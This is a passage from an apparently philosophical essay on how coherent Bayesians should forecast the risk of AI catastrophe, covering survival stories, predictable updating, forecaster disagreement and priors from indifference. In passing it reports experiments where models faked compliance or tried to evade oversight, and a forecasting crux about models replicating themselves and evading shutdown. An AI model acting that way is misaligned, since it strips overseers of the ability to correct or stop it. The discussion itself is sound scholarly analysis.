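- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
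- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. (Destruction here includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.) If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets a risk of 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates of each safeguard's chance of failure differ only by a factor of nine.

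Cappelen and colleagues see serious difficulties with every survival story, so they reject the optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the total risk below 5%, she must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

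They also say that their approach shifts the burden of proof to people who doubt the risk, who must now explain how humanity will survive. The arithmetic doesn't support this, because for a coherent person, a 40% credence that a safeguard will fail is the same opinion as a 60% credence that it will work. The approach may still help by drawing attention to assumptions that sceptics hadn't examined.

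The worry about stages applies here as well. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that it neglects futures in which many powerful AI systems hold one another in check. If the list of survival stories is incomplete, the method overstates the risk. He argues that adding a fifth category called "anything else" doesn't help, since nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's scenario as a fifth story and agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, though they doubt that it overstates the risk by much. But if the fifth story also has a 50% chance of working once the others have failed, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%, below the 5% they defend.

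The safeguards may also fail together. If two safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 25% if their failures are unrelated, but 50% if whatever defeats one would always defeat the other. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no view about the safeguards should estimate a higher risk than they might at first, because of how the safeguards depend on one another.

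In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc accepts the taxonomy but disputes Cappelen and colleagues' arguments that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals and will find power useful for pursuing them. Svarc replies that conflict need not end in destruction, since nation-states also have conflicting goals and nobody infers from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Similarly, a father wants some power and money to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he will seek more no matter the consequences. Svarc also finds the evidence of past alignment failures weak, partly because half of the examples in one list that Cappelen and colleagues cite are older than the training method they are meant to discredit.

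Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they are comparably strong, and that humans may be unable to deter much more powerful AI in the same way. They cite newer experiments in which advanced models faked compliance or tried to evade oversight. They add that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely to succeed, and that their argument needs only a modest chance of failure. This last reply is fair, but the total risk depends heavily on how large that chance is. Suppose someone gives each of the four safeguards a 50% chance of working, and Svarc then persuades her to raise the figure for alignment to 90%. Her total risk drops from 6.25% to 1.25%. People who disagree about alignment will therefore disagree about the total risk too, and the model doesn't help them settle which estimate of alignment is right.

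Dung suggests using the two methods to check each other. An argument like Carlsmith's covers only some routes to catastrophe (his leaves out people misusing AI, for example), so it gives a lower bound on the risk. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound. If a forecaster's lower bound is above her upper bound, at least one of her estimates is wrong.

Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% appears inconsistent with the 6.25% from four even chances, because the higher figure covers only the years to 2070 while the lower one covers millennia. The figures come from different people and use somewhat different definitions of catastrophe, but a person who held both would have a problem. She could fix it by lowering her credence in Carlsmith's premises or her confidence in the safeguards.

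### Expecting to change one's mind

Coherence also limits what a person can expect to believe later. Let H be the claim that an AI catastrophe will happen and E some evidence she may receive. The probability axioms imply that:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E).

If a forecaster plans to update by conditionalization, P(H | E) and P(H | not-E) are the credences in H she will hold after learning whether E is true. Her credence in H today must therefore equal the average of her possible future credences, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is. Philosophers call this kind of requirement reflection.

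Suppose a forecaster's credence in catastrophe is 5%, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that next year's models will raise it to 20%. Even if her credence would otherwise fall to zero, her expected future credence is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%, twice her current credence. To be coherent, she can assign at most a 25% chance to her credence reaching 20%.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, states the general rule that nobody should think their credence is more than 50% likely to double later, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. These limits apply even if the credence reaches the higher figure only briefly. To see why, suppose a forecaster starts at 5% and stops updating the moment she first reaches 20%. Her expected final credence must still be 5%.

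Carlsmith wrote the essay after noticing that many people became much more worried about AI each time an impressive new model appeared. This is reasonable if the model surprised them, but the more strongly someone expected it, the less her worry can rise, because P(H | E) can never exceed P(H) / P(E). If she was 95% sure that such a model would appear, seeing it can raise a 5% credence in H to at most 5.3%.

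In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 artificial agents living in a simulated town, and Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation. Yet a year earlier, he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like it. He thinks his gut feeling lagged behind what he already believed, and he suspects the same happens with AI risk.

A predictable change of mind can still be coherent. The rule constrains only the average of a person's possible future credences, so she can be nearly sure that her credence will rise if the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large. Someone at 5% might be 90% sure of moving up to 5.5%, provided that she would otherwise drop to 0.5%. Carlsmith thinks AI risk can work like this, because the danger depends on something likely but not certain, such as the arrival of AGI by some date.

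| Premises learned to be true | Credence in catastrophe | Chance, as of 2021, that they are all true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 65% |
| 1 and 2 | 9.9% | 52% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 21% |
| 1 to 4 | 38% | 14% |
| 1 to 5 | 95% | 5.4% |

A person with these credences should expect to become somewhat more worried, since she gives a 65% chance to learning that the first premise is true, but she should not expect to become extremely worried. In every row, the second figure multiplied by the third is 5.1%, so larger increases have to be less likely. Carlsmith's move from about 5% to more than 10% within roughly a year is also compatible with the rule, since a coherent person at 5% can think it almost 50% likely that her credence will rise above 10%.

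Another exception is when people decide their old estimate was a mistake. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds it foolish should drop it, and Carlsmith says he has had to do this himself. But someone who can already foresee calling today's estimate foolish has a reason to change it now.

The hardest exception to judge arises when a person doesn't trust her future self. She might predict that a frightening demonstration will raise her credence from 5% to 20%, and think that the increase will be due to panic. Her present 5% is then coherent, because the averaging rule covers only credences that she expects to reach by conditionalizing on what she learns. But a sceptic could use this excuse to dismiss any increase in worry that she foresees. The excuse is reasonable only if she has some reason to think that her judgement will be worse after the demonstration than it is now. Carlsmith's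 experience suggests that people can also err by staying calm about things they can't yet picture.

The forecaster who is at 5% and thinks she has an even chance of reaching 20% can therefore become coherent in three ways. She can raise her credence to 10% or more today, which is the kind of change Carlsmith recommends. She can decide that next year's models are less likely to alarm her than she thought, and lower her estimate of the chance of reaching 20% to one in four or less. Or she can keep both numbers and explain why she would be wrong to believe the 20% if she reached it. To choose among these, she needs a view about AI or about her own judgement.

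## Whether two forecasters with the same evidence can rationally disagree

Many Bayesians have hoped that differences between coherent priors matter less than they seem to, because shared evidence should gradually outweigh the priors. Mathematicians have proved theorems to this effect, but the theorems are of little help with forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### What the merging theorems prove

The best-known result comes from *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. It concerns two people with coherent credences about an endless series of observations, who meet two conditions:

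- Neither rules out what the other allows. If one of them gives some claim about the series a credence of 0, so does the other.
- Both see the same observations, without end, and conditionalize on all of them.

Each person must then have credence 1 that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their credences about the series will shrink towards zero over time.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir reached a similar result in 1982 for claims in a formal language that includes arithmetic. They assumed that the observations together would settle every question the language can express. Each person is then certain that her credence will approach 1 in any true claim and 0 in any false one. Two people who give a credence of 0 to the same claims will also expect their credences to merge.

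Neither theorem says how long this takes. Suppose an evaluator runs a safety test on one new AI model after another, and two forecasters predict whether the next model will fail. Both use the formula

forecast = (m × p + f) / (m + n),

where p is the forecaster's starting credence in a failure, n is the number of tests so far, f is the number of failures among them, and m is the number of tests she treats her starting credence as being worth. (Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2 and m is 2.) One forecaster starts at 0.1% and the other at 20%. If they use the same m, the gap between their forecasts is 19.9 × m / (m + n) percentage points, whatever the results. With m at 100, a thousand tests cut the gap to 1.8 points. With m at 10,000, the same thousand tests leave it at 18.1 points. Both pairs of forecasters meet Blackwell and Dubins's conditions.

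Two priors can fail the condition about not ruling things out even when both give positive credence to every finite run of passes and failures. Carnap's sequence prior and frequency prior are an example. A person with the sequence prior is certain that, over an endless series, the share of models that pass will settle at one half, while a person with the frequency prior gives that exact share a credence of 0. No number of tests will change either credence, so their opinions never merge.

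Even when the conditions hold, a person can be certain that she will converge and still fail to, because her certainty follows from her own prior. If nine models in ten go on passing, the person with the sequence prior is in a situation she was certain would never arise. The philosopher Gordon Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) describes learning problems on which open-minded Bayesians fail for nearly all possible series of data, in the topological sense of "nearly all", even though coherence requires them to be certain of success.

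An AI catastrophe by 2100 will happen once or not at all, and only the outcome is sure to settle the question. Until then, forecasters have a finite amount of evidence, most of it weak. A forecaster who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach 20%, and the same evidence would take someone who started at 20% to 98%. The two could even move further apart in the meantime without contradicting the theorems.

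### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes in full the project that ended with sceptical forecasters at 0.12% and concerned ones at 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament, and the researchers chose concerned participants they expected to put it above 10%.

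The 22 participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
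|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 (9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts) | 11 (all domain experts) |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of forecasts at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians' odds fell from 333 to 208, but argument can't explain much of the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap either. When the researchers asked for the best arguments on each side, both groups described their opponents' case much as the opponents did.

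The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on a few dozen of them. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The table shows how the answer would change the forecasts of a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

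| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators find the abilities, the two will disagree more. If they don't, Yael will become less worried and the gap will narrow. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes using a compromise between the pair's forecasts, about 22%, and estimate that the answer will remove around 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 of 22.7 points.

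Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap after the answer is 22.7 points, the same as today, because under the averaging rule Yael cannot expect to become less worried, and Blake's credence would hardly move. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because Blake expects Yael to come down. Under the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

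The two camps agreed on more than you would expect from their headline figures. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptic and 40% for the concerned participant, to at least one very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic said 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045.

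Part of the argument was about the burden of proof. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humanity will go on living alongside machines more intelligent than itself. A concerned participant called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success", because the sceptics multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go wrong, and called the concerned group's reasoning "default-failure", because that group multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go right.

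A coherent person gets the same total either way, as with Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories. Someone who decides that the other side must prove its case has already chosen a prior. How strong the case must be to justify acting is a separate question. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the bar for taking AI catastrophe seriously should be low. One of the sceptics agreed in effect, saying that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

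Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups kept their views because they "started with different priors" and learned little about the future of AI from talking to each other. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Karger, describes the differences as general ones. Sceptics expect gradual change and think the world is resilient, while concerned experts expect abrupt shifts, and the two sides also disagree about how well humanity can coordinate.

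Because these 22 people were chosen for their disagreement, their results cannot show how often people in general fail to converge. But in the earlier and larger tournament, four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing persuasive arguments, also did not materially move either specialists or superforecasters (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Results were more mixed among academics who had worked with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held, but people who disagree about the year 2100 cannot run such studies.

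### Whether the two sides have the same evidence

Some disagreement about AI may persist because people know different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. Experts in the second saw AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

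The people who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

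Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is thin. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people may read about safety because they are already worried. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, including a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

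Field's explanation fits the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration less well, because they had studied the arguments and could restate them. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the disagreement among AI researchers in general, but probably not much of a gap that remained after a median of 80 hours' work. One could still object that Blake and Yael had different evidence, since each had a lifetime of experience that they could not convey in any forum. Whether both could be rational if they had the same evidence is a philosophical question.

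### One rational credence or several

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence permits exactly one rational credence in each proposition. Permissivism is the view that uniqueness is false. If uniqueness is true and two forecasters with the same evidence assign credences of 0.1% and 20% to the same proposition, at least one of those credences is irrational.

The philosopher Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) by asking what it would be like to know that one's evidence permitted opposing conclusions. To apply his argument to AI, imagine a forecaster who knows that credences of 0.1% and 20% are both rational on her evidence. Someone offers her a pill that will give her one of these credences at random. The pill is as certain to give her a rational credence as weeks of study would be, so study seems pointless. If she already holds the 0.1% credence, keeping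 it seems arbitrary, because she accepts that the evidence does not favour it over 20%.

Thomas Kelly replies in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014) that what a person should believe may depend on her aims as well as her evidence. Following William James, he says that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who cares more about believing truths may reasonably believe a claim on evidence that leaves a more cautious person undecided. This reply works best for outright belief. It is less clear that it helps with our two forecasters, who would both say there will be no catastrophe if asked for a yes or a no, but who disagree about the probability. Permissivism also comes in degrees. One could accept that some evidence permits both 18% and 22% and still doubt that any evidence permits both 0.1% and 20%.

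In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield appeals to epistemic standards, meaning a person's ways of getting from evidence to opinions. A forecaster who has thought about her standards will consider them a good guide to the truth, and a better one than her opponent's. This gives her a reason to refuse the pill, which might leave her with a credence she now expects to be less accurate. The sceptic, for example, expects a squared error of 0.001 from her own forecast of 0.1% and 0.041 from a forecast of 20%.

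Under a strictly proper scoring rule, anyone with a coherent prior expects it to score better than any other. Someone who put the risk at 99.9% because of a dream could say the same. Schoenfield's reply shows that a person with reasonable standards need not find them arbitrary, but something else has to determine which standards are reasonable.

Meacham also argues, in *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2014), that White's case against permissive views fails. A Bayesian who allows many priors can reply that once a person has a prior and some evidence, conditionalization leaves her only one permissible credence. The pill might give her a credence that would be rational for someone else but not for her. Her prior can still be criticized as arbitrary, however. This reply also sets a standard that few forecasters could show they had met, since the sceptic's 0.1% is rational for her only if it follows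 from her prior and her evidence.

Pettigrew offers an account of where the permitted priors come from in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022). A person with no evidence cannot choose the prior with the best expected accuracy, because she needs a prior to work out what to expect. Pettigrew has her weigh the best and worst cases instead. In the simplest example there are two possibilities, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and she is considering a credence x in catastrophe of no more than 1/2. Her squared error will be x² at best, if there is no catastrophe, and (1 − x)² at worst. If she gives the best case a weight of w and the worst case a weight of 1 − w, she should minimise

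w × x² + (1 − w) × (1 − x)².

When w is at least 1/2, the minimum is at x = 1 − w. So someone who gives the best case a weight of 0.8 may start at 20%, and someone who gives it 0.999 may start at 0.1%. When w is 1/2 or less, the only permitted credence is 50%, which treats the two possibilities alike.

On this account, the risk is that of being inaccurate, so a forecaster does not reach 20% by being more afraid of extinction. The account is also symmetrical, since the attitude that permits 0.1% also permits 99.9%. It therefore limits how confident a forecaster may be, but not which outcome she may favor. Real forecasters do not start from nothing, and people who hold credences of 0.1% or 20% have already seen a good deal of evidence. A government that asks two advisers about AI would have little use for answers that differed by a factor of 200 because the advisers felt differently about large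 errors.

Defenders of uniqueness, for their part, still need to explain what determines the one rational credence, since coherence does not. Objective Bayesians look to freedom from bias, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions others who would also include virtues from non-Bayesian traditions in epistemology. Until a rule of this kind succeeds, defenders of uniqueness can say that our two forecasters cannot both be right about the evidence, but not which of them is wrong.

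### Common priors and where priors come from

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly have different credences, even if they have seen different evidence. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the people must be rational Bayesians with identical priors, and their rationality and posteriors must be common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

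A forecaster's credence carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose two forecasters both start at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The first sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/20 and moves to 0.1%. The second sees separate evidence with a ratio of 12.25 and moves to 20%. If they exchange credences, each can work out the other's likelihood ratio. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given either outcome, each can then multiply their own odds by the other's ratio. Both arrive at odds of 1 to 80, or about 1.2%, without describing their evidence to each other.

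Nothing like this happened in the adversarial collaboration, so at least one of the conditions must have failed. The participants may not have considered one another rational, or their priors may have differed. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls the assumption of identical priors "problematic". The assumption is natural for someone who believes in uniqueness, since rational people would then have the same credences whenever they had the same evidence, including before they had any. Permissivists have no reason to expect rational people to have identical priors.

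The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that people with different priors owe an explanation of how they came by them. He imagines that each person has credences about the process that gave everyone their priors, which he calls a pre-prior. His condition, pre-rationality, is that a person's prior in any claim E should fit this pre-prior:

prior in E = pre-prior in E, given who received which prior.

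Suppose the sceptic thinks that temperament and training gave her a prior of 0.1% for catastrophe and her opponent a prior of 20%. She also thinks the two priors could easily have been swapped, and that the process had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Her pre-prior probability of catastrophe must then be the same whichever of them received the low number. But pre-rationality requires it to be 0.1% if she received the low number and 20% if she received the high one, and she cannot satisfy both requirements. To keep her prior, she has to believe that its origin is connected with the facts about AI, and her opponent must believe the same about his, which is the origin dispute in Hanson's title.

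A sceptic might say that years of scored forecasting had taught her how seldom dramatic predictions come true. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest less flattering origins for a prior, including personality and social incentives. They noticed that the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group would be more open to new experiences. Neither trait has any obvious bearing on whether AI will kill people. By Hanson's standard, a forecaster who traced her prior to such a trait alone would have to abandon that prior.

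Coherence does not require pre-rationality, and a permissivist can reject it. Schoenfield holds that learning how one's upbringing shaped one's standards need not be a reason to give them up, provided that other standards were also permissible. Two people may also have different pre-priors, in which case pre-rationality only moves their disagreement from their priors to their pre-priors. Still, Hanson's demand is somewhat persuasive even without the formal condition, because a forecaster who can't explain why her prior should have anything to do with AI has little basis for calling her opponent's number a mistake.

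### Meeting an equally informed opponent

These positions give different advice to a forecaster at 0.1% who meets an equally informed opponent at 20%.

| Position | What she should do |
|---|---|
| White's uniqueness | Conclude that at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, and move towards 20% unless she has an independent reason to think the error is his |
| Kelly's permissivism | Ask whether different aims could explain the gap, and look for a mistake if they could not |
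| Schoenfield's permissivism | Check that she has applied her own standards properly, and stay at 0.1% if she has |
| Permissive Bayesianism | Stay at 0.1% if it follows from her prior and all her evidence, which now includes his opinion |
| Pettigrew's epistemic risk | Accept that he may have a different attitude to being wrong, and stay at 0.1% if her own attitude and evidence support it |
| Aumann's theorem | Keep exchanging credences until they match, or conclude that their priors differ or that one of them doubts the other's rationality |
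| Hanson's pre-rationality | Stay at 0.1% only if she has grounds to think that her prior has a more reliable origin than his |

Two reasonable ways of compromising with an opponent can give estimates that differ sixfold. Suppose one forecaster's estimate is 0.1%, her opponent's is 20%, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the one rational credence. She might adopt the average, about 10%, which multiplies her estimate by a hundred, while an opponent who did the same would only halve his. If they take the geometric mean of their odds instead, each changes their odds by a factor of 16, and they meet at 1.6%. Some philosophers would have them both suspend judgement.

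When two forecasters disagree, each has to decide whether the other is equally reliable. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that people should give equal weight to the opinions of those they consider as reliable as themselves. He added that this seldom settles large disputes, because the two sides disagree about so many related questions that neither considers the other equally reliable.

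The adversarial collaboration fits his description. One question asked participants how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers said by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts. The median sceptic would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons.

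It is sensible for a forecaster to trust people who reason well, but if she judges their reasoning by whether it leads to her own view of AI, she will never count anyone who disagrees with her as an equal. She needs a measure of reliability that doesn't depend on that view, such as accuracy on questions that already have answers. In the 2022 tournament, however, such accuracy was almost unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risk.

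## Indifference, maximum entropy and simplicity as rules for priors

Anyone who thinks that a credence of 0.1% or 20% in AI catastrophe is coherent but unreasonable needs a rule for choosing priors. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version on which a person whose total evidence supports neither of two claims more than the other should have equal credence in both. Someone who knows only that a die has six symmetrical faces should therefore have a credence of 1/6 in each face coming up.

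The principle is close to a truism if probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something, because someone with no more reason to believe one claim than another has equal reason to believe both. The philosopher Jon Williamson (2018) instead defends it on practical grounds, arguing that it minimises worst-case expected loss. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a credence of 1/2 gives a squared error of 0.25 whatever the answer, and any other credence risks a larger error.

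### Scales that disagree

Problems arise when the possibilities form a continuous range. In an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, someone knows only that a square's side is between 1 and 4 cm and wonders whether it is under 2 cm.

- If she spreads her credence evenly over lengths, her answer is 1/3.
- If she spreads it evenly over areas, which run from 1 to 16 cm², her answer is 3/15, or 1/5, because a side under 2 cm means an area under 4 cm².
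- If she uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of the side gets the same credence, her answer is 1/2.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose a forecaster knows only that some AI capability needs between 10^26 and 10^36 operations. The table shows her credence that fewer than 10^31 will be enough.

| What she spreads her credence over | Calculation | Credence |
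|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | (10^31 − 10^26) / (10^36 − 10^26) | about 0.001% |
| Logarithm of operations needed | (31 − 26) / (36 − 26) | 50% |
| Progress per operation (1 ÷ operations needed) | (10^−26 − 10^−31) / (10^−26 − 10^−36) | about 99.999% |

Choosing between the first and last rows is like choosing between litres per kilometre and kilometres per litre, though the last row may look contrived. Most AI forecasters would use the logarithmic scale, because computing power tends to grow by multiples. That reason is sensible, but it depends on knowledge about computing, and the principle was supposed to work for people who have no such knowledge.

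Meacham argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that every principle of this kind can take three forms, each with a problem. If people must be indifferent on every scale, they contradict themselves. If they may use any scale they like, the principle rules out almost nothing. If they must use one particular scale, someone has to explain why that scale is right.

### Changing the units

The statistician Harold Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to derive the right scale from the statement of the problem. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from the requirement that people with the same information have the same prior. Suppose one person measures the square in centimetres and another in inches, and neither has any idea how large it is. If the first person's figure for the side is x, the second's is qx, where q is the conversion factor.

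1. Both must give the same credence to the same range of physical lengths. Their probability densities f and g must therefore satisfy f(x) = q × g(qx).
2. Both are equally ignorant, so f and g must be the same function.
3. It follows that f(x) = q × f(qx) for every q, which is true only if f(x) is a constant divided by x.

Under this density, the credence in a range depends only on the ratio of its endpoints. The ranges from 1 to 2 cm and from 2 to 4 cm have the same ratio, so each gets 1/2. The corresponding ranges of area, from 1 to 4 cm² and from 4 to 16 cm², also get 1/2 each. The rule also gives the compute forecaster 50%, whether she counts operations or progress per operation.

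Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, applied similar reasoning to a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If a long straw is tossed at random onto a circle, how likely is the part inside to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Three ways of spreading credence evenly give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle does not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should not depend on either, and only 1/2 meets that condition. He and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the results of 128 successful tosses fitted his prediction.

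Jaynes granted that a precise enough machine could produce any pattern of straws. His prediction holds when people toss the straws with errors that are large compared with the circle, but no process like a careless toss determines how much compute a capability needs. The argument from units also requires real ignorance of scale. Jaynes called this an idealisation, since rescaling any earthly problem enough to turn an atom into a galaxy would change the problem. But AI forecasters know roughly how much compute existing systems used and how much the world could afford.

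The forecaster's credences also depend on the limits of the range. If she raises the upper limit from 10^36 to 10^46, her credence that fewer than 10^31 operations will be enough falls from 50% to 25%. If she removes the upper limit, the area under the curve becomes infinite, so she no longer has a probability distribution.

### Which claims the evidence treats alike

Roger White, the defender of uniqueness, thinks that the fault lies in the judgements people feed into the principle. His argument can be adapted to the compute example by dividing the range into 100,000 bands, each 10^31 operations wide. (The bottom band is very slightly narrower, because the range starts at 10^26.)

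1. Someone who favours the logarithmic scale judges that the evidence supports "in the bottom band" exactly as much as "above the bottom band".
2. Someone who favours the plain scale judges that it supports "in the bottom band" exactly as much as "in the second band".
3. If both are right, it supports "in the second band" exactly as much as "above the bottom band".

The last claim is absurd, since "above the bottom band" is true if the answer lies in the second band or in any of 99,998 others. At least one of the two judgements must therefore be wrong. White reaches this result without the principle of indifference.

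Meacham replies that White needs to explain when a person has no more reason to believe one claim than another. If having no more reason means that she ought to have equal credence in both, the principle of indifference only requires her to have equal credence when she ought to have equal credence. White's argument may show that the principle isn't contradictory, but a forecaster can't use it to decide which judgement to give up, so her answer could still be anywhere between 0.001% and 99.999%.

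White thinks indifference is easy to apply in many cases, such as a prize behind one of three doors. Meacham doubts even these. Someone who knows only that today is Monday or Tuesday could spread her credence evenly over 1/t, where t is the time since the universe began, and would then favour Monday (though by less than one part in a trillion). White seems right about the doors, because relabelling them doesn't change the problem. That reason doesn't extend to "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", which are not interchangeable.

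### Starting from what explains the rest

To choose among the possible symmetries, the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) that people spread their credence evenly only over the most basic possibilities, meaning those that explain the others.

In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, and leaves a lamp on if it is red and off otherwise. The credence that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we are indifferent between on and off, and 1/3 if we are indifferent among the three colors. Huemer prefers 1/3 because the marble's color explains the state of the lamp. In another example, a woman takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. The credence that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread credence evenly over times and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speeds. Huemer chooses 2/3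 because her speed determines her time.

An AI catastrophe is like the lamp, because whether it happens depends on what companies build, what goals their systems acquire and how governments respond. Huemer's restriction therefore rules out the argument that anyone ignorant about AI catastrophe should give it a 50% chance. But it doesn't give another figure, because nobody can list the basic possibilities. Huemer admits that people often don't know what the most basic level is. He suggests that they use the most basic level they are aware of, and revise their credences by some method other than conditionalization if they discover a deeper one. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how the restriction applies even to a factory that makes cubes of unknown size.

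Huemer's main aim was to explain why people should learn from experience. The sequence prior also comes from indifference, applied to sequences of test results, but under it past results never change the credence in another pass. Huemer argues that a fixed chance of passing would explain the results, so people should apply indifference to the possible chances instead. This leads to Laplace's rule, which gives a credence of 99% in another pass after 98 passes in a row. The argument works only if chances explain results. Some philosophers, following Hume, regard chances as summaries of what happens, and on that view indifference leads back to the sequence prior. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the view.

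Smithson asks why anyone should assume that the chance of passing stays the same. A rival hypothesis is that models had a fixed chance of passing until today and have no chance from now on. Both hypotheses make the 98 passes equally probable, so someone who starts with equal credence in both will give the next model only a 49.5% chance of passing, even if she finds the rival strange.

### Maximum entropy

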